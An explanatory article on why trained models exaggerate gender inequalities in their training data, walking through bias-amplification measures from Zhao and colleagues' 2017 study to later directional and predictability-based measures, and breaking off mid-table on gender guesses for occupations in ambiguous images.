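# Why trained models exaggerate the gender inequalities in their data, and how much of this the data explains

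## What does it mean for a model to overamplify a gender inequality?

A model overamplifies a gender inequality when the gender difference in its outputs is larger than the same difference in its training data. Researchers also call this bias amplification. For example, Zhao, Wang and colleagues found in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) that a model trained on photographs in which 67% of the people cooking were women labeled 84% of the cooks in new photographs as women.

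These models learn from examples. For a classifier, the simplest kind, each example is an input, such as a photograph, paired with a label, which is the recorded answer for that input, such as "cooking" or "woman". The examples used for learning form the training set. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers in many small steps to bring its outputs closer to the recorded labels. Researchers then run the finished model on examples they held back, called the test set. The training rate is the share of one gender among the training examples with a given label, and the predicted rate is the same share computed from the model's outputs on the test set. When both sets come from the same source, women should be about 67% of the cooks in the test photographs, as they are in the training photographs, so a change in the pictures cannot explain a predicted rate of 84%. The effect surprises people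 because they would expect a model's predictions to match the statistics of its training data. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) notes that amplification suggests they do not always match.

A classifier first computes probabilities, perhaps 70% for "woman" and 30% for "man". A decision rule then turns these into a single answer, usually by choosing the most probable. Training adjusts the probabilities, but Zhao and colleagues counted the final answers.

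A model amplifies a gender inequality only if it makes more errors in one direction than in the other. If 100 test photographs of cooking show 67 women and 33 men, a model that labels 84 of the people as women must have mistaken at least 17 of the men for women, which is more than half of them. A model that made no errors, or that mistook as many women for men as men for women, would still count 67 women and so amplify nothing. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) derives the same condition for the automated scoring of students' work: the gap between native speakers and learners of English grows when the model gives undeserved high scores mostly to the native speakers and undeserved low scores mostly to the learners.

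### Gender labels

All such figures depend on gender labels, which the people in a dataset rarely supplied themselves. For imSitu, a collection of images of people engaged in activities, Zhao and colleagues used a binary gender "as perceived by annotators". Their other image collection, COCO, has no gender labels, so they made some from the five captions that accompany each image. They labeled an image "man" or "woman" if any caption contained that word, and dropped images whose captions mentioned both. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024), a survey, calls such labels proxies for the real values and notes that earlier work has studied gender only as a binary variable. Anyone who fits neither category is therefore either missing from the statistics or mislabeled.

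For very large datasets, software guesses people's gender. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) assigned a perceived gender to people in a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, which developers use to train image models. They used three existing models to label a sample of three million detected people, kept mainly the cases on which all three agreed, and trained a new classifier on those. They then ran it on almost 200 million detections, labelling each as female, male, mixed or unclear. Two people checked 648 of the images. The classifier had never confused a man with a woman, but it had sometimes assigned a gender where the checkers chose "unclear", relying on clothing when most of the person was out of view. Wherever annotators or software infer gender from dress or surroundings, the training rate already reflects some stereotyping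 before any model learns from the data.

### The definition and the four origins of bias

Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, give overamplification a formal definition. They wrote it for software that processes text, though nothing in it is specific to text:

Q(Ŷ | A) ≁ Q(Y | A)

Here A is a human attribute such as gender, Y is the label in the training data and Ŷ is the model's prediction. Q(Y | A) is the distribution of labels among people with a given attribute, and the struck-out tilde means "is dissimilar to". A model overamplifies when, among people with a given attribute, the distribution of its predictions differs from that of the training labels. For example, if 10% of the women and 5% of the men in a training set carry the label "cooking", a model that applies the label to 13% of women and 3% of men overamplifies.

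The formula covers more than amplification. It would also count a model that shrank the gap to 8% and 7%, since those figures differ from the training data too. Shah and colleagues give the direction in their prose, where they describe a small difference that becomes much more pronounced in the predictions. Later definitions include the direction in the formula. *BRIDGE the Gap*, for instance, defines amplification as the gap between groups in the predictions minus the gap in the data, so a positive result means amplification and a negative one means the model has reduced the difference.

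The formula also measures how often each gender gets a label, whereas the cooking figures measure women's share of the people given the label. The two measures usually rise and fall together, but not always. If a model applied "cooking" to 20% of women and 10% of men, twice the true rate for each, the gap between the genders would double from five points to ten, but women's share of the cooks would stay the same.

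Overamplification is one of four origins of bias in Shah and colleagues' framework, each of which enters at a different stage of making a model. It arises when the model is fitted to the data. Label bias is error in the labels that varies with an attribute such as gender or race. In one of their examples, annotators of hate speech make more mistakes on posts by Black authors. Selection bias is a mismatch between the people behind the training data and the people on whom the model is later used. For example, software that identifies parts of speech was traditionally trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles, most of them written by middle-aged white men, and it is most accurate on their language. Semantic bias arises in embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words inside a model, where "doctor" may lie closer to "he" than to "she". Hovy and Prabhumoye later added a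 fifth origin, research design, which *On the Origins of Bias in NLP* (2023) describes mainly as the field's preoccupation with Indo-European languages, especially English.

Shah and colleagues hold that overamplification can occur even when labels and sampling are both sound. Their full formula includes the condition that the training distribution matches the ideal one, meaning the distribution the model ought to produce in use. The annotators have made no slanted mistakes and the sample represents the population, but the predictions still diverge from both distributions. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to pick up on imperfect evidence. If the person at the stove in a photograph has turned away from the camera, for example, the stove is imperfect evidence of gender, because "woman" would be the right guess about two times in three in the cooking data. A model that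 relies on the stove in every doubtful case will guess "woman" in nearly all of them, and this can happen without any prejudice from annotators, collectors or programmers.

Shah and colleagues only sketch this mechanism. They ran no experiment to test it, and the evidence they cite for image models comes from Zhao and colleagues. Shah and colleagues' categories also overlap, because they say that semantic bias can produce overamplification. A model's embeddings have often already been trained on other text that its builders never see. Whether a distortion from those embeddings counts as the model's doing or as inherited from the data depends on whether "the data" includes that text.

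### Three baselines

Whether a model amplifies a gender inequality also depends on the baseline its outputs are compared with. Suppose women are 60% of the seed sorters (an invented occupation) in a model's training images and 80% of those in the national workforce, and the model shows women in 70% of the pictures it generates of seed sorters. The model exaggerates the inequality by ten points compared with its training data, but understates it by ten points compared with the workforce. Compared with an equal split, the share of women is 20 points too high, but ten of those points were already in the training images.

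Published work uses all three baselines, often under the same name. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of image generators, defines the "amplification gap" as the difference between a model's outputs and United States workforce statistics, and also marks the 50% line. In those statistics, 92% of hair stylists are women, compared with 31% in the pictures from Stable Diffusion XL. That is a large distortion, but an odd case of amplification, because the model has turned a large female majority into a male one. A measure of distance from an equal split that ignored direction would score the model as an improvement, at 19 points from parity against the workforce's 42. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) does use distance from parity, comparing the models' pictures with labour statistics, once for the United States and once for the world. Neither paper's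 calculation uses the training data, so neither can show how much a model has added to what it learned.

For that purpose the training data is the only suitable baseline, and amplification in the strict sense is an excess over it. Dehdashtian and colleagues point out that this baseline also does not presuppose that parity is the goal. Other definitions of bias require a decision about what the outputs ought to look like, and Shah and colleagues concede that people may not agree on this. The present share of women among computer scientists, for example, is a fact, but most people would not consider it ideal. Because the training-data baseline avoids that decision, a finding of no amplification shows only that the model does not exaggerate the inequality in its data. A model that labels exactly 67% of cooks as women amplifies nothing but is as lopsided as its data. For this reason, Hall and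 colleagues warn against reading a score of zero as a sign that a model is unbiased.

### Data problem or design problem

One view is that models reproduce the biases in their data, so the way to fix a biased model is to train it on better data. The computer scientist Yann LeCun wrote in a June 2020 tweet, reproduced in the online AI magazine The Gradient, that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He was discussing a system that reconstructed faces from blurred photographs and made everyone look white. He wrote that it had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system would make everyone look African if it learned from a dataset from Senegal. His example concerns race, but the reasoning also applies to gender.

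The best argument for this view is a proof by Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, about models trained only to reduce prediction error. As such a model's average error approaches the lowest achievable, the model also approaches calibration within each group. This means that among the women to whom it gives a 70% probability of some label, about 70% have that label, and the same holds among the men. A model calibrated this way gives each gender an average probability equal to that gender's actual rate, so its probabilities do not amplify the inequality. The guarantee does not extend to the answers a decision rule produces from those probabilities, and it is weak for a model whose error is still far from the lowest achievable. The view also has empirical support. Girrbach and colleagues could predict 60–70% of the gender bias in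 two widely used image models, CLIP and Stable Diffusion, from simple counts of how often each gender appeared alongside particular words in the training data.

The opposing view is that a model's design also contributes to bias. Sara Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, called the belief that a model merely reflects its dataset "surprisingly sticky" and argued that some design choices are better than others. Developers choose what quantity training should minimise, how large the model is and how long it trains. Dehdashtian and colleagues observe that models trained on the same biased data can be more or less biased depending on choices like these. If the bias in the outputs varies while the data stays fixed, the data cannot be the whole cause.

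Hooker also notes that repairing a dataset is expensive and requires knowing in advance which attributes will cause trouble and having complete labels for them and their proxies. Few datasets have such complete gender labels. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) go further in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, arguing that some biases of language models are absent from the training data, such as a preference for text written by other language models. Most of their examples have nothing to do with gender, so they are at most weak evidence about gender amplification.

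Someone who blames the data can accept that the model's 84% exceeds the data's 67% and still maintain that the imbalance in the photographs produced the excess and that balanced photographs would remove it. This is compatible with blaming the design, since those who do so can accept that a model has nothing to amplify when its data contains no gender difference. The two sides disagree about what would happen if one changed only the model or balanced only the data, and researchers have tried both.

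## How is amplification measured, and what did the first measurements find?

Zhao and colleagues devised the first measure of amplification for their 2017 study, and most later measures correct some flaw in it. They applied it to two image collections, imSitu and COCO. Each of imSitu's roughly 125,000 photographs is labeled with a verb for the activity and a noun for every role in the scene, so a photograph of cooking might have "woman" as the agent and "spatula" as the tool. Zhao and colleagues dropped verbs that seldom describe people, such as "wagging", which left 212 verbs and about 60,000 photographs. The model had to predict the verb and fill in the roles. From COCO they took 25,000 photographs and kept 66 types of object that often appear with people. For these photographs, the model had to identify the objects present and classify the person as a man or a woman.

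In both models, a neural network turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and a conditional random field, a statistical model that scores combinations of answers, picked the combination with the highest score. Part of the score depended on pairs of answers, such as "cooking" with "woman" as the agent, so the models could use one answer as evidence for another. Designers want this because it often produces the right answer when the visual evidence is weak.

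### The bias score

The measure starts from a bias score for each output o (a verb or an object) and each gender g:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of times o and g occur together, and the sum runs over all genders g′. The score is the share of people with label o who have gender g. Computed on the training labels it is the training rate, written b\*, and computed on the model's outputs it is the predicted rate, written b̃. The mean amplification is then

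(1 / |O|) Σ [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)]

where |O| is the number of verbs or objects, and the sum includes only those pairs in which b\*(o, g) is greater than 1/|G|, with |G| the number of genders. With two genders the cutoff is one half, so each verb enters the average once, on the side of its majority gender. Cooking contributes 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. A verb whose majority shrinks contributes a negative number. The calculation needs no correct labels for the new photographs, only the assumption that they resemble the training photographs.

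The paper's abstract gives the cooking result in different numbers, which are easy to mistake for shares. It describes cooking as "over 33% more likely" to involve women than men in training, and reports that the model raises the disparity to 68%. Both figures are differences between women's and men's shares, in percentage points. Women were about 67% of the cooks in the training set and men about 33%, a gap of roughly 34 points. In the predictions, the shares were 84% and 16%, a gap of 68 points. In the usual sense of "more likely", a cook was about twice as likely to be a woman as a man in the training photographs, and about five times as likely in the predictions.

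### The first results

Both collections were heavily skewed before training. In imSitu, 64.6% of the verbs had more male agents than female, and men made up 71% of the agents of those verbs on average. For nearly half of all verbs, at least 70% of the agents were the same gender. In COCO, 86.6% of objects appeared more often with men than with women.

The mean amplification was 0.050, or five percentage points, on imSitu photographs the model had not seen. It was 0.072 for verbs that were already more than 70% one gender. Women were 60% of the people "serving" in the training set but 88% in the model's predictions, and men's share of the people "tuning" rose from 88% to 100%. But only 45.75% of the verbs showed any amplification. For the rest, the model kept the majority gender's share the same or reduced it.

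The COCO results were similar. Mean amplification was 0.036, 65.67% of the objects showed amplification, and the mean for strongly skewed objects was 0.081. The model associated keyboards and computer mice with men more than the training data did, by over ten percentage points each, and it associated knives, forks and spoons more with women. The paper's results table gives the mean for the same photographs as 0.032, not 0.036. On a second set of held-back photographs, the means were 0.042 for imSitu and 0.040 for COCO, so the effect is about the same size whichever figure is correct.

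These models also made many mistakes, which matters because amplification consists entirely of errors. The imSitu model got both the verb and the noun for a role right only about 24% of the time.

### How errors add up to amplification

Suppose a model knows each person's gender and has to decide who is cooking. A false positive is a person whom it wrongly labels as cooking, and a false negative is a cook whom it misses. For either gender,

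people labeled "cooking" = people really cooking + false positives − false negatives

*BRIDGE the Gap* turns this count into a formula for amplification. Dividing by the number of people of each gender gives rates, and subtracting the men's equation from the women's leaves the amount by which the model widens the gap between them. Applied to women and men, the formula is

amplification = (FP for women − FP for men) + (FN for men − FN for women)

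where FP and FN are false positives and false negatives as fractions of all people of that gender. The following invented counts show how it works.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test photographs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Really cooking | 100 | 50 |
| Cooks the model misses | 10 | 30 |
| Others it labels as cooking | 40 | 10 |
| Total labeled as cooking | 130 | 30 |

As in the earlier example, the true rates are 10% for women and 5% for men, and the model's are 13% and 3%. The formula gives an increase in the gap of (0.04 − 0.01) + (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.05, from five points to ten. Women's share of the cooks rises from 67% to 81%. The model doubles the gap even though it makes only 90 errors on 2,000 people, an accuracy of 95.5%.

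If each type of error were split evenly between the genders, the same 90 errors would leave the gap at five points. Accuracy still limits how much the gap can grow, because the increase cannot exceed the women's false-positive rate plus the men's false-negative rate. A model with no errors therefore cannot widen the gap, as long as the test photographs have the same proportions as the training photographs.

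Wang and Russakovsky (2021) point out in *Directional Bias Amplification* that removing amplification does not conflict with accuracy, whereas satisfying many other measures of fairness can. For example, requiring a model to apply a label equally often to both genders conflicts with accuracy whenever the true rates differ.

The effect can be small in a fairly accurate model. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, models that scored school science answers with accuracies of about 89% to 94% widened the gap in top scores between native speakers and language learners by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, which was 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap already in the data.

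### Flaws in the first measure

Wang and Russakovsky reanalyzed the COCO predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released and found that the 2017 measure gives the wrong result for some of them. Men are 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so the measure classes ovens as a male object. But men are about 71% of the people in COCO as a whole, so a photograph with an oven is less likely than average to show a man. The model exaggerated this link between ovens and women, which lowered men's share among the predicted oven photographs by ten points. Because the measure had classed ovens as male, it counted this amplification as a reduction in bias.

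The measure can also give very different scores to equally serious errors. Suppose a training set has 50 women, 40 of them painting, and 50 men, 10 of them painting, so that women are 80% of the painters. One model is right about every woman but never labels a man as painting, so all 40 of its painters are women and the amplification is 0.20. Another model is right about every man but labels every woman as painting, so women are 50 of its 60 painters and the amplification is only 0.033. Both models make ten errors, all in line with the stereotype.

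Wang and Russakovsky's most important objection is that the measure combines two kinds of error. A model may predict the wrong task because of a person's gender, for example by missing a keyboard when a woman is using it. It may also predict the wrong gender because of the task, for example by labeling a woman at a keyboard as a man. Both errors raise men's share of predicted keyboard users, which rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the released predictions. Wang and Russakovsky checked the two errors separately. They found that the model predicted keyboards too rarely in photographs of men, in 0.20% of them when 0.32% contained one. But in photographs that did contain keyboards, it labeled 78% of the people as men, compared with the training rate of 70%. The amplification came from how the model predicts gender, so changing how it detects keyboards would not have removed it.

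The model's tendency to guess "man" too often explained nearly all of the COCO result. It answered "man" for 75.6% of the images, while men were present in 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky raised the threshold, the probability above which the model answers "man", until it gave that answer as often as men appeared. This reduced the mean amplification from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' correction method had reduced it only to 0.021.

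A general lean toward "man" can look like amplification for dozens of separate objects. Men are the majority for 86.6% of the objects, so if their share rose by 4.4 points for every object, most of the scores would rise by 4.4 points and the rest would fall by the same amount. The average score would be about 0.032 (3.2 points), even if the model had exaggerated no link between gender and any particular object. The lean is still an exaggeration, because men were already the majority in the collection. But it is a single error in how the model guesses gender, and it shows little about what the model learned about keyboards or ovens.

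### Directional amplification

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement measure gives two numbers, one for each direction. Both use the formula

BiasAmp→ = (1 / |A||T|) Σ [y·Δ + (1 − y)·(−Δ)]

where |A| is the number of genders, |T| is the number of tasks, and the sum runs over every pair of a gender a and a task t. The switch y is 1 if the pair occurs together in the training data more often than it would by chance, that is, if P(a, t) > P(a)P(t), and 0 otherwise. This comparison takes the overall number of men and women into account, so ovens count as linked to women. The term Δ is the change from the data to the predictions, and it depends on the direction:

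- from gender to task, Δ = P(t̂ | a) − P(t | a)
- from task to gender, Δ = P(â | t) − P(a | t)

A hat marks a prediction. In the first direction, the person's true gender is fixed and only the predicted task can be wrong, while in the second, the true task is fixed and only the predicted gender can be wrong. The arrow shows which label stays fixed and does not imply causation. When a pair is rarer than chance, the formula reverses the sign of Δ, so that making it even rarer also counts as amplification.

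In the table of cooks above, the women's rate rises by 0.03 and the men's falls by 0.02, which the new measure counts as +0.02. The average is 0.025, half the figure from *BRIDGE the Gap*, which adds the two changes instead of averaging them. Both models of painters now score 0.1. The new measure's drawback is that it needs correct labels for the test photographs, which the 2017 measure did not.

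To test whether the two directions can be separated, Wang and Russakovsky trained models on COCO photographs with the people partly or completely covered. When the person is hidden, a model can predict gender only from the surroundings. Amplification from task to gender rose from 0.027 with the original photographs to 0.049 with the people fully covered. Amplification from gender to task fell from 0.0009 (indistinguishable from zero) to −0.005. The value of the 2017 measure almost doubled, from 0.010 to 0.019, which would suggest that hiding people's gender makes a model more biased in general.

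The near-zero figure for the original photographs means that, on average, these models barely exaggerated the link between a person's gender and the objects they detected. They did exaggerate the link between the objects and the gender they guessed. Wang and Russakovsky note that few applications need a model to predict gender, and that developers can remove this kind of amplification completely by leaving that prediction out.

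Their measure still depends on the choice of baseline. They gave a language model called FitBERT sentences with a blank to fill and measured how strongly it linked occupations to "he" or "she". They then compared the same answers with three baselines. Amplification from occupation to pronoun was 0.137 against an equal split, 0.037 against counts from English Wikipedia, which was part of the underlying model's training text, and −0.125 against United States labor statistics.

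### Combinations of labels

Measures that take one label at a time can miss amplification in combinations of labels. In imSitu, men are the majority both among people unloading things and among people indoors, but women are the majority among people unloading things indoors, often laundry or dishes. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, extended both earlier measures to cover every combination of labels that occurs in the data. (Dora Zhao, the first author, is not the Zhao of the 2017 paper.)

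They demonstrated the problem with pictures of handwritten digits, which they divided into two arbitrary groups. They turned some corner pixels white so that no single pixel was linked to either group, but certain pairs of pixels were. One pair appeared with the first group 80% of the time in the training set and 99% of the time in the model's predictions. The single-label measures gave zero, while the multi-attribute version of the 2017 measure gave 9.2 out of a maximum of 100.

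The multi-attribute measure also takes the absolute value of each change, so that increases and decreases cannot cancel out, and reports the variance alongside the mean. Because of the absolute value, a model that shrinks every gap in its data gets a positive score, just like a model that widens them. A high score therefore means that the model departs from its data, but doesn't indicate in which direction.

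Combinations also divide the data into small groups. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, argue that existing measures fail when some groups are rare or when the test set differs from the training set. They propose a variant, Scaled Bias Amplification, intended to separate the model's contribution from differences between the sets.

### Balanced data

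The 2017 measure and its directional successor both need an imbalance in the labels. If exactly half of the people with every label are women, no pair passes the 2017 measure's cutoff, and the result is zero whatever the model does. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, give the example of a collection that shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, but where the people wearing hairnets are mostly women and the hairnets are unlabeled. A model could learn to associate hairnets with women and use them to guess gender, while both measures stayed at zero.

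Their measure, Directional Predictability Amplification (DPA), replaces counting with prediction. To measure the direction from gender to task, they train a small auxiliary model, called an attacker, to guess the true task labels from people's gender. They train a second attacker to guess the main model's predicted task labels, again from people's true gender. If the second attacker does better, the main model has tied its answers more closely to gender than the data did. With Ψ as the score of each attacker,

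DPA = (Ψ for the model − Ψ for the data) / (Ψ for the model + Ψ for the data)

The other direction works the same way, with the attackers predicting gender from the true task. Before comparing the two scores, Tokas and colleagues randomly corrupt some of the true labels until the labels are as inaccurate as the model's predictions. Otherwise the model's ordinary errors would distort the comparison. An older leakage-based measure also uses attackers, but it does not separate the two directions.

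DPA lies between −1 and 1 and measures relative change. A rise in Ψ from 0.90 to 0.95 gives about 0.03, while a rise from 0 to 0.05 gives 1. Tokas and colleagues defend this by arguing that introducing bias into unbiased data is worse than adding a little to data that is already heavily biased. But the formula also gives 1 for a rise from 0 to 0.001, so readers need the underlying scores to judge whether a high value matters.

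Tokas and colleagues ran a test on COCO photographs with equal numbers of men and women for each of 12 objects, covering progressively more of each person. A separate analysis of which pixels the model used confirmed that it relied more on the background to guess gender as more of the person was covered. DPA from task to gender rose from 0.02 to 0.10, while the 2017 and directional measures stayed at zero.

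DPA treats data as unbiased only when every combination of gender and task is equally common, which makes it unsuitable for some data. Tokas and colleagues describe a company that hires 50 of 200 male applicants and 25 of 100 female applicants. The rate is 25% for both, so the data are unbiased under Wang and Russakovsky's older directional measure. They are biased under DPA because the four counts differ, so DPA may understate the bias a model adds. Tokas and colleagues recommend Wang and Russakovsky's measure for cases like this.

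### Captions

Counting how often words occur together works badly for models that describe a photograph in a sentence instead of choosing from a list of labels. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) note in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* that such a count would treat "cooking" and "making dinner" as different activities, and would find the same activity in "a man is cooking" and "a man is not cooking".

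Their measure, LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning), tests how well a classifier can guess a person's gender from the rest of the caption. They first replace words such as "woman" and "he" with a neutral marker, in both the human captions and the model's. They also replace any word in the human captions that the model never uses, because people use a richer vocabulary than models. They then train one classifier on each set of captions. Each classifier's score is its average confidence in the correct gender, counting wrong guesses as zero. LIC is the score for the model's captions minus the score for the human ones. A positive result means the model's captions reveal more about gender than the human captions do.

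All nine captioning models that Hirota and colleagues tested had positive LIC scores in their main results, from 3.7 to 11.8. The highest score was for a model with the Equalizer, an addition intended to reduce gender bias by making the model choose gender words from the image of the person. The Equalizer cut the rate at which the model named the wrong gender from 12.9% to 7.7%, but it raised LIC from 7.2 to 11.8. LIC rose because, after choosing a gender, the model tended to add words that fit the stereotype, even for things not in the picture.

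The same paper shows how much the ranking of models depends on the measure. All numbers in the table are in hundredths, and higher numbers mean more amplification.

| Captioning model | LIC | 2017 measure | Object to gender | Gender to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 8.6 | 4.01 | 3.85 | 0.28 |
| Att2in | 7.6 | 0.32 | 3.60 | 0.29 |
| NIC+ | 7.2 | 6.07 | 2.08 | 0.17 |
| NIC+ with Equalizer | 11.8 | 5.08 | 3.05 | 0.20 |

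Each column has a different worst model. NIC+ has the highest score of all nine models on the 2017 measure and the lowest when amplification is measured from object to gender. Someone could therefore defend several of the captioning models as the least biased, depending on the measure.

LIC scores also change with the classifier. When Hirota and colleagues used the language model BERT to read the captions and adjusted it for the task, the lowest score, 3.7, became −0.8. Nair, Tokas and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring directional bias amplification in image captions using predictability*, found larger differences. For one captioning model, LIC was 29.6 with one classifier, 5.2 with a second and 3.1 with a third. They also object to how LIC handles words that a model never uses. If these include "stick" and "baby", then "a man is holding a stick" and "a woman is holding a baby" become the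 same sentence after the replacements. This hides a stereotype in the human captions and makes the model look worse by comparison.

Their alternative, DPAC, adapts DPA to captions. It replaces a word the model doesn't use with the nearest word it uses, such as "fruit" for "blueberry". To separate the two directions, gender to object and object to gender, it hides either the gender words or the object words and trains attacker models to predict the hidden words. It weights these predictions by how common each gender and object is. Like DPA, it then divides the difference between the model's score and the human score by the sum of the two. With DPAC from object to gender, eight captioning models kept the same ranking whichever of three classifiers Nair and colleagues used.

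According to the paper's summary, all eight models amplify bias, but its table of results shows amplification in only one direction. The scores from object to gender are all positive, ranging from 2.3 to 11.9 on a scale of 100, while those from gender to object are all negative, ranging from −8.9 to −39.4. By the paper's own definition, the negative scores mean that the models weakened the link between a person's gender and the objects the models mentioned. DPAC also ignores verbs, so it treats a man eating a steak and a man cooking one as equivalent.

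### What a single average hides

In the 2017 results for imSitu, individual verbs changed much more than the mean amplification of 0.050 suggests. If 45.75% of the 212 verbs showed amplification, that is 97 verbs. The other 115 contributed zero or less to the mean, so the majority gender's share must have risen by an average of at least 11 percentage points across the 97. Zhao and colleagues also counted 154 verbs for which this share differed from the training rate by more than five points. At most 97 of these can be increases, so the share must have fallen by more than five points for at least 57 verbs.

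Some of this movement is probably chance. If the held-back photographs were split evenly among the verbs, each verb had fewer than 60. A share of about two-thirds, estimated from so few photographs, typically varies by around six points from one sample to another. The 28-point rise for "serving" is hard to explain by chance, but a five-point change for a single verb could easily be chance.

Increases and decreases can also cancel out almost completely. In one of Zhao, Andrews and Xiang's experiments with digits, the bias score for one pixel rose by 0.61 and another's fell by 0.60, and the average was close to zero. In a version of imSitu that they had balanced label by label, amplification from task to gender was 0.7 on a scale of 100 with ordinary averaging and 11.9 with absolute values. However, using absolute values stops chance variation from cancelling out, which raises the result even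 when a model has no consistent lean.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest reporting a separate value for each pair of gender and task, which DPA cannot provide because its attackers work on all the labels together. They also recommend training each model several times and giving confidence intervals, since models that differ only in their random starting values can be equally accurate and still amplify by different amounts. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 gave no error bars for their fairness results.

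## Does forcing the model to give one answer explain it?

The simplest explanation of amplification is that the decision rule must choose a gender for every person, even when it is hard to see. If a model has learned that 67% of the people cooking are women, and nothing in the unclear photographs separates the women from the men, "woman" is the better guess for every unclear photograph of a cook. Always answering "woman" is correct for about 67% of these cooks, while answering "woman" at random 67% of the time would reproduce the training rate but be correct only 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²).

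Let u be the share of cooking photographs in which the gender is unclear. If the model labels all the clear photographs correctly and answers "woman" for all the others, then

predicted rate = 0.67(1 − u) + u

If 40% of the photographs are unclear, the predicted rate is 80%. The published rate of 84% would require 52% of the photographs to be unclear.

The model in this example gives each cook whose gender is unclear a 67% probability of being a woman. Its probabilities are therefore calibrated, and adding them up would show no amplification.

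*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for calibrated models that take the most probable answer. Amplification is largest when the input carries no information, because every case then gets the most common label, and there is none when the model identifies every label with certainty. In between, the excess for any label is at most the average probability the model gives to wrong labels. In the cooking example with 52% unclear photographs, this limit is 23 percentage points and the actual excess is 17. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) adds that even the most accurate possible classifier may amplify bias, in which case any change to remove the effect would reduce accuracy. This happens when the input is weaker evidence about the class than the classes' overall shares are.

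Dong and colleagues also measured the effect of forcing one answer, but for race rather than gender. They used a commercial voter file that labeled each voter with the most probable race, as estimated by software. In North Carolina, where voters also report their own race, the file showed 28.2% fewer African-American voters than the self-reports. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of this shortfall, and choosing only the most probable race accounted for the other 11.9. Drawing each label at random according to the probabilities removed the 11.9 points but lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 77.6%.

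The cooking calculation assumes that each photograph shows gender either perfectly or not at all. With partial evidence, the decision rule can also shrink a majority. Suppose 40 of 100 cooks are plainly women and each of the other 60 has a 45% chance of being a woman. Women are still 67 of the 100, but a model that picks the most probable answer labels only 40 as women. Dong and colleagues found one such reversal in New Mexico, where the forced answer reduced the share of the most common group. Reversals like this may account for some of the verbs whose majority shrank in the 2017 study. The calculation also assumes that women are 67% of the unclear cooks, as they are of all cooks, and that the model has learned this figure correctly.

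### Amplification in the probabilities

If forcing the model to give one answer were the whole explanation, amplification would vanish when measured from the model's probabilities. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, using imSitu and the same type of model as the 2017 study. For each activity, they added up the probability the model gave to a man doing it across all test photographs, and divided this by the total probability for a man or a woman doing it. They compared the result with the rate in the training data.

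To their surprise, the probabilities also amplified the inequalities. They report significant amplification in about half of the activities, and an average amplification of 3.2 percentage points. They then adjusted the probabilities to match the training rates closely, and took the most probable answers again.

| | Probabilities | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean amplification | 0.032 | 0.097 |
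| Mean amplification after the adjustment | −0.005 | 0.067 |
| Activities over five points from the training rate, before the adjustment | 109 | 173 |

The table gives two estimates of how much the decision rule contributes. Before the adjustment, the rule added 0.065 to the amplification already in the probabilities. After the adjustment, the probabilities no longer amplified on average, but the answers still did, by 0.067. Both figures are about two-thirds of the original amplification of 0.097. The estimates come from one model, which got only about 23% of its predictions right, so the proportion could be quite different for a better one. The counts in the last row also include activities that moved toward balance, so they measure departures from the data and not only amplification.

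Jia and colleagues left out images whose labels did not indicate a gender. The "unclear" photographs in the forced-answer argument must therefore be ones that annotators could label but the model could not, which is plausible given how inaccurate the model is.

The remaining third needs another explanation, because a model trained to match the probabilities in its data should not amplify the inequality before the decision rule is applied. Jia and colleagues suspected overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. As their model overfitted, its probabilities moved closer to 0% and 100%. Such overconfidence can amplify the inequality, just as forcing one answer can. If half the photographs of cooks were unclear, and the model gave those cooks an 85% probability of being women instead of 67%, the average probability would rise from 67% to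 76%. Jia and colleagues did not test whether overfitting was the cause.

Their result also affects how to interpret Wang and Russakovsky's finding that raising the threshold for "man" removed almost all the amplification in COCO. A higher threshold can compensate equally well for a decision rule that exaggerates accurate probabilities or for probabilities that were too high.

### Photographs that hide gender

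A more direct test is to show models pictures of people whose gender isn't visible. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) did this with four vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. For each of 15 occupations, an image generator made 60 pictures of faceless or obscured figures at work, and a person discarded any with visible signs of gender.

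When they asked the models to describe what the person was doing, three of the four almost always gave gender-neutral answers. The fourth, LLaVA, was neutral for most occupations but called 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners male. They then asked each model to guess "male" or "female" in one word.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" answers (range across the four models) |
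|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 58–88% |
| Chef | 26% | 100% |
| Scientist | 49% | 88–98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

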